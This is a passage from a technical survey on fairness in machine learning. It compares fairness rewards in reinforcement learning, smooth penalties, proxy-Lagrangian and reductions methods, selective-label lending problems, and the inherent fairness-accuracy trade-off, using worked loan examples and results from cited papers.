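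The choice of gain function strongly affects how much each group's progress counts. In the experiments, Lear and Zhang used the difference between the cubes of two credit scores because they reasoned that progress is harder at higher levels. Before scaling, a step from 7 to 8 counts as 169 and a step from 1 to 2 counts as 7, so a group with low scores would need about 24 steps from 1 to 2 to match one step from 7 to 8.

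Lear and Zhang also split C into three parts using two imaginary policies. The first refuses everyone, so any gap under it comes from the environment. Under the second, people's scores change as they do under the real policy, but at each step the program counts only the gain they would have made without a loan. Comparing the two imaginary policies shows the delayed effect of loans, which move people to states where later gains are larger or smaller. The rest of the gap is the direct effect of each loan on the borrower's next score.

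Benefit fairness requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have an equal chance of getting one, whatever their group. If both groups have the same distribution of expected benefits, benefit fairness makes the direct effect zero. Otherwise, benefit fairness can conflict with the aim of a zero direct effect.

The experiments used a loan simulator in which a score rises by 1 after repayment, falls by 1 after default, and can also drift up or down by 1 for unrelated reasons. Lear and Zhang estimated the repayment probabilities from two sets of real loan records. In two of the three settings, the disadvantaged group starts with lower scores. In the third, both groups start alike, but the disadvantaged group is more likely to drift downwards.

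In all three settings, the new method had a smaller gap in qualification gains than plain PPO, A-PPO and a version of the method in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*. Lear and Zhang acknowledge that this was to be expected, because only their method trained on that measure. The method's profits were fairly competitive. Adding a penalty for benefit unfairness tended to lower profits, but reduced the gap further in one setting. Training changed the direct effect more than the delayed effect, so the method was better at correcting a loan's immediate effects than its later ones. The results appear only as graphs, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

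### A minimum for every group

A third approach requires each group's return to reach a minimum instead of penalising the gap between groups. This removes the incentive to lower a better-off group's return, because doing so doesn't help a worse-off group reach the minimum. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, note that if a policy maximises the worst-off group's return, every group does at least as well as under any policy that gives all groups the same return.

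A floor is also easier to turn into rewards. For a floor c, a sequence of H steps and a multiplier λ_g for each group g, the reward at each step becomes

r + Σ_g λ_g (r × [1 if the person is in g, otherwise 0] − c/H)

If a decision yields a reward of 1 for someone who belongs to two groups with multipliers of 0.5 and 0.2, it counts as 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, minus a constant that doesn't depend on the decisions. While the multipliers stay fixed, maximizing this adjusted reward is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The program finds a good policy for the current multipliers, raises the multiplier of a group that is below the floor, and repeats.

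People can belong to many groups at once, as older women on low incomes do, and twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million combinations. Eaton and colleagues avoid checking every combination by using an optimisation routine that searches for the group furthest below its floor. They prove that their method is efficient if the number of states is manageable. For larger problems, they prove the same for groups defined by combinations of characteristics, provided that another algorithm can solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Their experiments use a simpler algorithm that converges, but without a useful limit on how long it takes. On simulated networks, it kept average violations low for all groups.

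The guarantee applies to a random mixture of policies, so one policy in the mixture may leave a group far below the floor while another makes up for it. People who live under only the first policy don't benefit from the second. Eaton and colleagues therefore describe a variant that penalises shortfalls without giving credit for surpluses. The floor also applies to a group's total return rather than its average per person, so a small group may need a lower floor than a large one. The method allows different floors for different groups, but someone has to choose them.

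Other methods guarantee limits on the gaps between groups. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) enforces demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step, and proves that both the violations and the lost reward shrink towards zero as training continues. A policy that meets these constraints can still widen the gap in scores, as in the two-round lending example. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the difference in returns between every pair of groups in every task. Its algorithm starts with a policy known to meet the limit and uses it until there is enough data to try others. The upper bound on the number of episodes that use this starting policy grows with the number of possible decisions, the cube of the number of states and the fourth power of the episode length. With two decisions, 100 states and ten steps, those factors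 alone multiply to 20 billion, although a worst-case bound may be far higher than the number needed in practice.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) studies simple policies that prioritize improving people's scores. It proves that these "long-term investment" policies lose little compared with the best policy that ignores fairness.

### When refused applicants reveal nothing

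Decisions also affect what the bank can learn, because it sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a model gives applicants without a credit history a 0.4 chance of repaying, when the true figure is 0.7. The bank refuses them all, so its records never contain the repayments that would correct the model.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proved that a deterministic rule can get stuck in this way permanently. If the first rule is stricter than the best one, and retraining never leads the bank to approve a kind of applicant it previously refused, no amount of retraining will produce the best rule. This can happen with learning methods that change a rule only when it makes mistakes on its training data, because the data include no applicants whom the bank wrongly refused.

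The remedy is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. This is a different reason for randomising decisions from the need for a smooth gradient, and it applies even if the reward is differentiable. The chance can be small. If the bank approves 5% of 1,000 applicants without a credit history, about 35 of the 50 borrowers will repay, which is enough to show that 0.4 is too low. Importance weighting makes up for the applicants it refused by counting each of the 50 as 20 people. The gradient of the bank's profit is then

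E[d(y − c) ∇log π(d | x) / π₀(approve | x)]

where π₀ is the policy that collected the data, d is 1 if the new policy π approves the applicant and 0 otherwise, y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and c is the cost of a loan. Kilbertus and colleagues also tested a policy that always approves people whom it expects to be profitable and randomises only among the others.

Their objective is meant to penalize the squared gap between groups, but the formulas contain mistakes. The penalty term in the objective has a plus sign, which would reward a gap. The gradient has the correct minus sign but omits the gap as a factor, so it always pushes down the same group's benefits, even when that group is behind.

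On the COMPAS data, without a fairness penalty, deterministic rules achieved slightly higher utility at first. The exploring policies soon overtook them, and by about the hundredth of 200 rounds their total utility was higher too. Their demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps were also consistently smaller. With a penalty, the exploring policies could close either gap but lost some utility. Kilbertus and colleagues caution that the COMPAS data probably has a selective labels problem itself, and they assume that decisions do not change the population.

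*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption. It also shows that a fairness measure can be badly misleading if it covers only approved applicants. Every group in that set has an approval rate of 100%, so the equal opportunity gap is always zero.

They fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, which introduces a different error. Suppose the bank wants to compare the share of each group that would repay. It refuses 60% of group B, and the model underestimates those applicants' chances of repaying by 0.1 on average. Group B's share then looks 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 lower than it is. A policy could shrink the measured gap by changing whom it refuses, without changing the true gap. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap is at most ω if the measured gap and the net error from the predictions are each at most ω/2. For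 example, keeping both within 0.05 keeps the true gap within 0.1.

The bank can't observe the prediction error among people it refuses, so the method estimates it from similar people whom the current or an earlier policy approved. This estimate fails if no policy has approved anyone similar, so the training algorithm encourages exploration. In simulations based partly on real data, the method achieved fairness and performance comparable to those of a program given every applicant's true outcome.

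## When does a reward do better than a smooth fairness penalty?

If a dataset has the right answer even for refused applicants, a designer can train a classifier directly, without exploration. Several ways to make that classifier fair are older than fairness rewards, and most of them replace the count of decisions with a smooth penalty.

### Covariance with the decision boundary

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed a measure of unfairness based on the decision boundary, the line that separates approvals from refusals. Write f(x) for a person's signed distance from the boundary, which is positive for an approval. Let z be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and let p be group A's share of the population. The demographic parity gap is exactly

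gap = average of (z − p) × [1 if f(x) > 0, otherwise 0], divided by p(1 − p)

For the ten loan applicants, p is 0.5, the average is 0.05 and the gap is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The penalty replaces the bracket with f(x), which turns the average into the covariance between group and distance. If f(x) is the score minus 0.5, the covariance is 0.04. Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.16, the difference between the groups' mean scores, which has a useful slope.

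The substitution loses information about where the boundary lies. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved that adding the same constant to everyone's f(x) leaves the penalty unchanged. For the bank, this means that the penalty is the same at every threshold, although the gap is not:

| Threshold | Approved in A | Approved in B | True gap | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
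| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.04 |

A flexible model can also satisfy the penalty without changing any decision. If it moves the group B applicant who already gets a loan from 0.8 to 1.6, the covariance falls to zero but the gap remains 0.2. A simple linear model is less able to move one person without moving the others.

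Lohaus and colleagues found both problems in real data. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they predicted whether a person was smiling from 38 labels such as "black hair", and compared women with men. Adding the covariance constraint to a linear model cut the smooth gap from 0.51 to 0.02, but the true gap only from 0.25 to 0.21. On the Adult data, a flexible model had a true gap of 0.20 with the constraint and 0.21 without it.

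Penalties that follow the count more closely also have problems. One method combines an upper bound on the gap with a lower bound. On simulated data, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model could satisfy both bounds if the limit on the gap was 1.13 or less, and a gap can never exceed 1. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) replaces the indicator with tanh(c × max(0, f(x))), where c is a constant. This is zero for everyone refused and levels off at 1 for clear approvals, so moving an approved applicant far from the boundary gains little. On simulated data, it followed the true gap better than the earlier penalties did. But the curve is flat for refused applicants, so their own terms in the penalty do nothing to raise their scores.

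### Probabilities in place of decisions

A common alternative is to penalise the difference between the groups' average probabilities of approval. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so one applicant can't offset a whole group, but the penalty can still be zero when the decisions are very unequal:

| Group | Probabilities of approval | Mean | Approved at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.51 | 100% |
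| B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.51 | 40% |

A policy trained by reward has the same defect if the bank applies a threshold after training. Its expected parity gap is also the difference between the two means, so the linearised rewards for approvals lead to the same solution. Sampling decisions and weighting them by those rewards gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that the smooth penalty gives exactly. If the program sums over "approve" and "refuse" instead of sampling, the two methods are identical.

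The policy has equal expected approval rates across the two groups if the bank keeps drawing decisions at random. This may not be an attractive way to lend, because everyone in group A has close to a 0.5 chance of approval, while the chances in group B range from 0.15 to 0.90. A shared reward based on the absolute gap in each batch also favours probabilities close to 0 or 1, which brings the policy closer to its thresholded version but doesn't guarantee that the thresholded gap is small.

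### FARO and reward models

The method of Choi and colleagues, FARO, applies a penalty on probabilities to the reward models used in training language models. Such a reward model scores possible responses to a prompt, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If it scores the preferred response r₁ and the other r₂, it assigns the people's choice a probability of

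1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. The hard decision is whether this probability exceeds 0.5, which means the model ranks the pair as people did.

For demographic parity, FARO limits the differences between groups' average probabilities. It compares each group with one reference group, so nine groups need eight comparisons instead of 36. If every group is within 0.05 of the reference, no two groups can be more than 0.10 apart. Other versions compare people with the same outcome, or the same value of a characteristic that the model may legitimately use, such as age.

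Choi and colleagues' guarantee for the true gap depends on their claim that the smooth gap is an upper bound on it. The two groups with equal means are a counterexample, because their smooth gap is zero but their gap in hard decisions is 0.6. The proof also averages the parameters from successive training rounds, a step that relies on convexity, which neural networks lack.

The smooth gap may still be the right target for a reward model, because language-model training uses the scores themselves, not only which response ranks first. On US census employment data, the demographic parity version reduced the gap in average probabilities from 0.037 to 0.007. Its accuracy was 0.889, compared with 0.877 without a constraint.

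Choi and colleagues also trained reward models on preferences grouped by people's backgrounds, then used them to choose answers in BBQ, a test that includes questions the given information cannot answer. The table shows the demographic parity version's results on those questions.

| Language model | Bias score, original | Bias score, FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
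| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 63.91 | 63.20 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 42.14 | 46.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 58.97 | 59.18 |

Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. But the comparison is with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on the same preferences without the constraint, so some of the improvement could come from the preference data.

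### Setting the weight by the true gap

The proxy-Lagrangian method uses a smooth penalty and still aims at the true measure. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, describe training as a game between a player who chooses the model's parameters θ and a player who chooses the weights λ. Let gᵢ(θ) be the amount by which a true measure exceeds its limit, and let g̃ᵢ(θ) be a smooth version of it. The two players then have different objectives:

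- θ minimises λ₀ × (classification loss) + Σ λᵢ g̃ᵢ(θ)
- λ maximises Σ λᵢ gᵢ(θ)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Only the first line needs derivatives of the measures, so the second can use the counts. Cotter and colleagues argue that the counts are what matter, because real limits such as the "80% rule" apply to the number of positive predictions and not to a smooth approximation of it.

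Suppose the bank allows a gap of at most 0.1 in either direction, and training has reached the probabilities in the table of equal means. The smooth difference is zero, but the true gap is 0.6 in favour of group A, so the weight on that violation rises. Because the smooth term is a signed difference and can go below zero, the larger weight pushes group A's probabilities down. When they reach 0.49, group A's approval rate drops from 100% to zero and group B is ahead by 0.4. The weight on the opposite violation then rises and pushes group A's probabilities back up.

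A random mixture of the two models is acceptable, even though neither model is acceptable on its own. If the bank uses the first model for 40% of applicants and the second for 60%, both groups have an expected approval rate of 40%. Cotter and colleagues prove that such a mixture never needs more models than the number of constraints plus one, which is three here. Without that result, the bank might have to store a model from every round of training. The bank has to draw a model separately for each applicant, because drawing one each morning would produce a gap of 0.6 on some days and 0.4 in the other direction on others.

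Their proof requires a smooth version that is never smaller than the true measure. A difference in mean probabilities doesn't meet this condition, so the guarantee does not cover the example, though it still shows how the weights work. A stricter smooth version does not make the final limit stricter, because the weights respond to the true measure. Cotter and colleagues point out in their longer paper that this leaves more room for a good solution than enforcing the smooth limit would.

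Choi and colleagues name the proxy-Lagrangian as their training method, but they also use the smooth gap to set the weights. With the equal means above, that gap would not make FARO's weights rise.

SearchFair, the method of Lohaus and colleagues, is simpler. It trains a model on the classification loss plus λ times a smooth signed gap, measures the true gap and adjusts λ. It starts from two values of λ, usually 0 and 1, that favour opposite groups. Each round trains a model at the midpoint, which then replaces the end that favours the same group. Ten rounds narrow the range to less than 0.001. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so some value between the ends makes the gap zero. One condition is that the training problem is strongly convex, and so has a single best solution. The proof therefore does not extend to ordinary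 neural networks.

The table compares the methods on CelebA with linear models, averaged over ten runs. Error is the share of wrong predictions.

| Method | True gap | Smooth gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Covariance constraint | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The two methods that use the true gap to set the weight removed most of it, although the smooth gap barely changed.

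The results were weaker on other datasets. On Adult, both methods brought the parity gap to 0.02 or less, but their error was 0.24, the same as predicting a low income for everyone. On the small German credit dataset, no method clearly improved on unconstrained training. The covariance constraint did much better when Lohaus and colleagues chose the models' other settings by measured fairness instead of accuracy alone. It then matched the two stronger methods on most datasets, though not for linear models on CelebA. Measuring the true gap at some stage seems to matter more than the exact form of the penalty.

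### Training without the measure's derivative

The reductions approach of Agarwal et al. needs no smooth version of the fairness measure. It includes the fairness weight in the loss for each possible decision and passes these losses to an ordinary classification program. For the ten applicants, suppose an error adds 0.1 to the loss, λ is 0.3 and group A has the higher approval rate. Approving an applicant then raises the loss by 0.3/5 = 0.06 in group A and lowers it by 0.06 in group B.

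| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 0.06 | 0.10 | approve | 0.04 |
| A, would default | 0.16 | 0 | refuse | 0.16 |
| B, would repay | −0.06 | 0.10 | approve | 0.16 |
| B, would default | 0.04 | 0 | refuse | 0.04 |

The label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. If λ rises above 0.5, the labels in the first and last rows switch. The extra costs are the negatives of the linearised rewards, but the program doesn't sample decisions or compute a policy gradient. After each round it measures the true gap, adjusts λ and trains another classifier. The result is a random mixture of these classifiers, as in the proxy-Lagrangian method.

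The method works with any classifier that accepts weighted examples, including decision trees, which have no gradient. The guarantee assumes that the training program can nearly solve each weighted problem. In practice, most programs minimise a smooth loss as an approximation to the number of errors, but the fairness measure is not approximated.

The approach also restricts the choice of measure to averages over groups that the decisions don't affect, such as "women" or "women who would repay". Predictive parity requires equal repayment rates among approved applicants, and the decisions determine who is approved. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) explains that such a measure doesn't fit because it is a ratio whose denominator depends on the classifier. A reward can handle such a ratio through the quotient rule, as with long-run approval rates, and so can a smooth penalty.

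If the bank cannot retrain its classifier, it can adjust the decisions afterwards. Each score threshold gives a group a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and choosing at random between two thresholds can give any pair of rates on the line between their two pairs. To satisfy equalised odds, the bank needs a pair that all groups can reach. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) shows how to find the best one and how to allow small differences between groups. Strict equality may leave every group but one with lower accuracy than its scores would allow, because the bank has to randomise some of their decisions. The bank also needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

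### The same weights as rewards and as a loss

Eshuijs and colleagues made one of the closest comparisons between rewards and ordinary training, because both methods used the same group weights. They aimed at equal opportunity in a dataset of 393,423 short biographies, BiasBios. A person of gender g in profession a has the weight

W = 1/(2 × share of gender g in profession a)

The data contain 17,236 female nurses and 1,735 male nurses, so each woman has a weight W of 0.55 and each man 5.47. The two genders then have the same total weight, and the average weight in every profession is 1. In the reward version, the reward is W for a correct prediction and −W for a wrong one. In the supervised version, W multiplies the example's classification loss.

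Eshuijs and colleagues tested three algorithms that learn from rewards, of which only PPO is a policy gradient method. DQN uses a neural network to predict the reward for each label and usually picks the label with the highest prediction. LinUCB predicts each label's reward with a linear model and adds a bonus for labels whose rewards are still uncertain.

In their second dataset, Emoji, the task is to classify tweets as happy or sad. The two groups are tweets in African American English (AAE) and tweets in Standard American English (SAE). In the training data, 80% of happy tweets are in AAE and 80% of sad tweets are in SAE. The table gives accuracy and gaps in percentage points, and training time relative to supervised learning without weights.

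| Training method | BiasBios accuracy | BiasBios gap | BiasBios time | Emoji accuracy | Emoji gap | Emoji time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no weights | 81.0 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 72.3 | 38.1 | 1.0 |
| Supervised, weighted | 80.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 75.5 | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| PPO, weighted | 79.2 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 75.4 | 14.4 | 3.0 |
| DQN, weighted | 79.2 | 10.1 | 57.4 | 70.8 | 10.0 | 30.2 |
| LinUCB, weighted | 74.6 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 75.3 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
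| Supervised, balanced subset | 79.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 75.4 | 10.4 | 0.8 |

On the biographies, the weighted supervised classifier was the fairest and trained much faster than any of the reward methods. LinUCB was the weakest method there. On the tweets, it had a slightly smaller gap than weighted supervised learning at almost the same accuracy, though the difference was within the variation between runs. DQN had the smallest gap on the tweets but lost nearly five points of accuracy, and PPO had the largest gap of the weighted methods. Discarding examples until the groups are balanced, a much simpler remedy shown in the last row, matched PPO almost exactly on biographies and did better than PPO on tweets.

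The biography results probably make the reward methods look fairer than they are. PPO and DQN failed to recognise two of the rarest professions. A model that never identifies a member of a profession has a true positive rate of zero for both women and men, so that profession contributes a gap of zero. The failure does show up in the macro-averaged F1 score, which accounts for missed members and false identifications in each profession and gives every profession equal weight. PPO scored 66.0 and DQN 66.4, against 71.7 for weighted supervised learning.

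One likely reason is that a program that learns from rewards gets evidence that a label is right only when it tries that label, which seldom happens for a rare profession. Eshuijs and colleagues also tried weights that favour rare professions as well as rare genders, but PPO's accuracy fell to 45.8%, while the supervised classifier reached 72.1%. When they kept only eight professions with plenty of women and men, the two approaches performed almost equally. DQN reached 86.2% accuracy with a gap of 2.2 points, and weighted supervised learning reached 86.3% with a gap of 2.4.

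Eshuijs and colleagues' reward contains no measured gap, so their experiment compares two ways of learning from the same information. It does not test the main argument for rewards, because they left non-differentiable fairness measures to future work. The true gap still influenced the results, because they used it along with accuracy to select the best version of each model.

### Rewards for rare groups in clinical data

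Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, trained a variant of DQN to predict from blood tests and vital signs whether emergency patients had COVID-19. They wanted equalised odds across ethnic groups and, in a second experiment, across hospitals. The model gets a larger reward for a correct prediction if the patient's ethnic group is rare in the training data, and a larger penalty for a wrong one if the diagnosis is rare. Like Eshuijs and colleagues, they did not put the fairness measure itself into the reward.

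They compared this model with several others, including a neural network whose loss gave more weight to patients from rare groups. The table lists the reward-trained model first and the weighted network second. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a rate across groups, so a smaller spread is fairer. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the model classifies correctly.

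| Test | Spread of true positive rates | Spread of false positive rates | AUROC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 by ethnicity, Portsmouth | 0.047 / 0.056 | 0.037 / 0.035 | 0.834 / 0.876 | 0.512 / 0.650 |
| COVID-19 by ethnicity, Birmingham | 0.057 / 0.070 | 0.041 / 0.052 | 0.849 / 0.866 | 0.574 / 0.725 |
| COVID-19 by ethnicity, Bedfordshire | 0.030 / 0.057 | 0.010 / 0.040 | 0.923 / 0.918 | 0.691 / 0.834 |
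| COVID-19 by hospital | 0.010 / 0.033 | 0.040 / 0.055 | 0.879 / 0.894 | 0.622 / 0.686 |
| Intensive care discharge by ethnicity | 0.032 / 0.032 | 0.022 / 0.033 | 0.829 / 0.843 | 0.539 / 0.606 |

The reward-trained model had the smaller spread in eight of the ten comparisons. It also had lower specificity in every test and lower AUROC in four of the five. Among 1,000 uninfected patients in Portsmouth, it would wrongly flag 488, compared with 350 for the weighted network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that low specificity can strain hospitals through extra tests and costs.

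Adversarial training penalises a classifier if a second model can guess the patient's group from its output. Classifiers trained this way had a higher AUROC than the reward-trained model in four of the five tests, and the smallest spread of false positive rates in both Portsmouth and Birmingham.

The reward-trained model differs from the weighted network in two ways that could each have affected fairness. Its reward also depends on how rare the diagnosis is, and a training episode ends whenever it misclassifies a patient with the rarer diagnosis. Comparing reward-trained models with and without the ethnicity weights gives a better idea of what those weights did. Adding them reduced the spread of true positive rates from 0.155 to 0.057 in Birmingham and from 0.055 to 0.030 in Bedfordshire, but only from 0.048 to 0.047 in Portsmouth.

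Petrović and colleagues trained on a group fairness measure itself, but their model also differed from the comparison models in other ways, so their result does not isolate the benefit of using the exact measure.

### Conditions that favour each method

A smooth penalty is the better starting point for a bank that has a labelled dataset, a known fairness formula and a classifier that learns by gradient descent. Using the same expected gap as the reward signal would only add sampling noise. The bank should choose the fairness weight by measuring the gap in its final decisions, after applying any threshold. If people or other programs use the scores directly, as with a reward model, the gap in average scores may be all that matters.

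Reductions suit classifiers such as decision trees, and adjusting the decisions afterwards suits a bank that bought its classifier and can't retrain it. Both methods may require random decisions. If the law or the bank's rules require the same answer for identical applicants, the bank has to choose a deterministic classifier and measure its fairness gap again.

A reward is more useful when there is no formula to differentiate, for example when a human auditor judges each decision, although black-box search is another option if the policy has few parameters. A reward also suits rankings and texts, where there are too many possible outputs to list and the measure applies only to complete outputs. The case for a reward is strongest when decisions change who applies later or which outcomes the bank observes, because a fixed dataset does not show what would have happened under a different policy.

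## What does fairness cost in accuracy, and how can the reward mislead?

A bank that wants a smaller gap between groups usually has to accept more errors, whether it trains with a reward or a smooth penalty. Some of these errors follow from the fairness measure, so no training method can avoid them, while others come from the method used. A program can also raise its fairness reward without helping anyone.

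### Errors that no method can avoid

Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and 60 people in A would repay a loan but 40 in B would. A perfect predictor approves exactly these 100 people, which gives a demographic parity gap of 0.2. To close the gap, the bank can approve 20 people in B who would default, refuse 20 people in A who would repay, or do some of each. At least 20 of the 200 decisions would then be wrong, so accuracy would fall by at least 10 percentage points. Requiring equal opportunity instead doesn't reduce accuracy here, because the perfect predictor already approves everyone who would repay.

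Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general rule. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |share who would repay in A − share who would repay in B|

To prove this, let r be the share of each group that the bank approves. Whichever people it picks, at least |0.6 − r| of its decisions in A and at least |0.4 − r| of those in B are wrong. These two shares add up to at least 0.2. If the bank allows a gap between the groups' approval rates, the minimum sum falls by the size of that gap, so with a gap of 0.1 the perfect predictor still loses at least 5 points of accuracy.

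The bound does not depend on group size. If B made up only 10% of applicants, the bank could close the gap by approving 60% of B, which would lower overall accuracy by only 2 points. But a fifth of its decisions about people in B would be wrong.

The bound also applies to total errors rather than added ones, so a predictor that already makes mistakes may lose much less accuracy. If the scores of the ten loan applicants are their true chances of repaying, the 0.5 threshold is wrong 26% of the time. Also approving the group B applicant who scored 0.4 closes the parity gap and raises the error rate to 28%. Equal opportunity can no longer be met without losing accuracy, because the threshold approves 80% of the expected good payers in A but only 64% of those in B. Approving the same extra applicant raises B's share to 82%, with the same 2-point increase in error.

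### Errors that the method adds

Zhao and Gordon also applied adversarial training to the Adult data, with a second network (the adversary) guessing each person's gender. They varied the weight on defeating it:

| Weight on the adversary | Error | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.028 |

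A weight of 5 removed five sixths of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap. Most of that second loss came from the method. If a developer used the weight-5 model for seven people in eight and predicted a low income for the rest, the gap would be 0.028, the same as at weight 50, but the error would be only about 0.176.

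A more general way to separate the two costs is to estimate the lowest possible error at every level of unfairness. A method's distance above that curve is its own cost. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, do this without training a classifier. They need only each person's group and true chance of a positive outcome. For demographic parity, the most accurate rule approves people whose chance is above

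- 0.5 + λ/(2 × A's share of the population) in the favoured group A
- 0.5 − λ/(2 × B's share of the population) in group B

When the groups are the same size, the cut-offs are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ, which also maximise the linearised reward for the ten applicants. Sharma and colleagues estimate the cut-offs on one part of the data, then estimate the resulting error and gap on another.

Sharma and colleagues compared this curve with the results of several training methods, including reductions and the penalties from *fairret*. The estimated curve lay below all of them except one method that aims at a different lower bound. Many methods also missed the lowest possible error even without a fairness constraint, which they suggest may be due to overfitting. Comparing such a method's fair model with a perfect benchmark would overstate how much error the constraint adds, because the method makes some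 of those errors without it.

The method's weak point is that it needs the true probability of each label. Sharma and colleagues could calculate these probabilities for synthetic data, and for a set of photographs they averaged labels from many people. For Adult they used estimates from a logistic regression, so that curve is only as accurate as the regression.

Limited data adds a further loss. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) bound how far a designer with a finite sample can end up from the best trade-off, and show that the loss falls unevenly on the groups. Collecting more data from one group can therefore matter as much as the choice of λ.

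### The trade-off curve and random mixtures

At λ = 0 the program searches for the most accurate policy. As λ rises, the policies it finds have a smaller gap but lower accuracy, and they trace a trade-off curve. Most methods need a separate training run for each point on the curve. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* aims to avoid this by learning a whole family of classifiers at once. The user then picks a trade-off after training, which takes one run of the model.

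Randomised policies can reach points that no fixed rule reaches. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example that we can write as eight loan applicants:

| Group | File | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 4 | 3 |
| B | Good | 2 | 1 |
| B | Poor | 2 | 0 |

The people in A have identical files, so a fixed rule must approve all of them or none. Demographic parity then requires the same decision for everyone in B. Either way, four of the eight decisions are wrong. A randomised policy can instead approve each person in A with probability 1/2 and approve only the two people in B with good files. Both groups then have an expected approval rate of 50%, and the expected number of errors falls to three.

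The advantage comes from the tie between the four people in A. If the chances of repaying are spread continuously, so that no large group shares the same value, the fixed cut-offs of Sharma and colleagues are already optimal. Without a fairness constraint, randomising never improves accuracy. Agarwal and Deshpande also acknowledge that randomising may give the same person a different answer on a second application.

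Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves a related result for equalised odds, measuring both unfairness and usefulness by mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. If each fixed rule is a point on a graph of usefulness against unfairness, a mixture of two rules can reach any point on the line between them. Mixing therefore fills in every dent in the curve of best trade-offs, and two rules are always enough to get arbitrarily close to the best available point. Along the filled-in curve, each further equal reduction in unfairness lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before.

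Xu defines the unfairness of a mixture of rules as the average unfairness of the individual rules, as if an observer knew which rule the program had drawn. This prevents two rules that are unfair in opposite directions from cancelling out, as they would under an expected parity gap. With the expected gap, a bank could meet its target by mixing two rules that are each badly unfair.

If the bank can't randomise, the trade-off curve keeps its dents, and a fixed λ can miss good policies inside them, as it did in the cosine problem. Suppose the bank has three rules, with scaled error and unfairness of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). For any two weights that add up to 1, the middle rule scores 0.6 and one of the others scores 0.5 or less, so no weighting selects the middle rule. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by minimising the larger of the weighted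 terms instead of their sum. With equal weights, this selects the middle rule, which scores 0.3 while the others score 0.5.

### The price of learning fairly

Bandit theory instead measures regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best policy while it is still finding out what works.

Joseph and colleagues require that a learner never favour a worse option over a better one. The best policy satisfies this rule because it always picks the best option, but the rule can reduce reward during learning. At first, the learner doesn't know which of two options is better, and it has to give both the same chance until it is confident. If it can't yet tell the first of three options from the second, or the second from the third, it has to give all three equal chances, even if the first is clearly better than the third.

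With k options, an ordinary learner can start to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, but Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair learner needs a number proportional to k³. For ten options, ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10.

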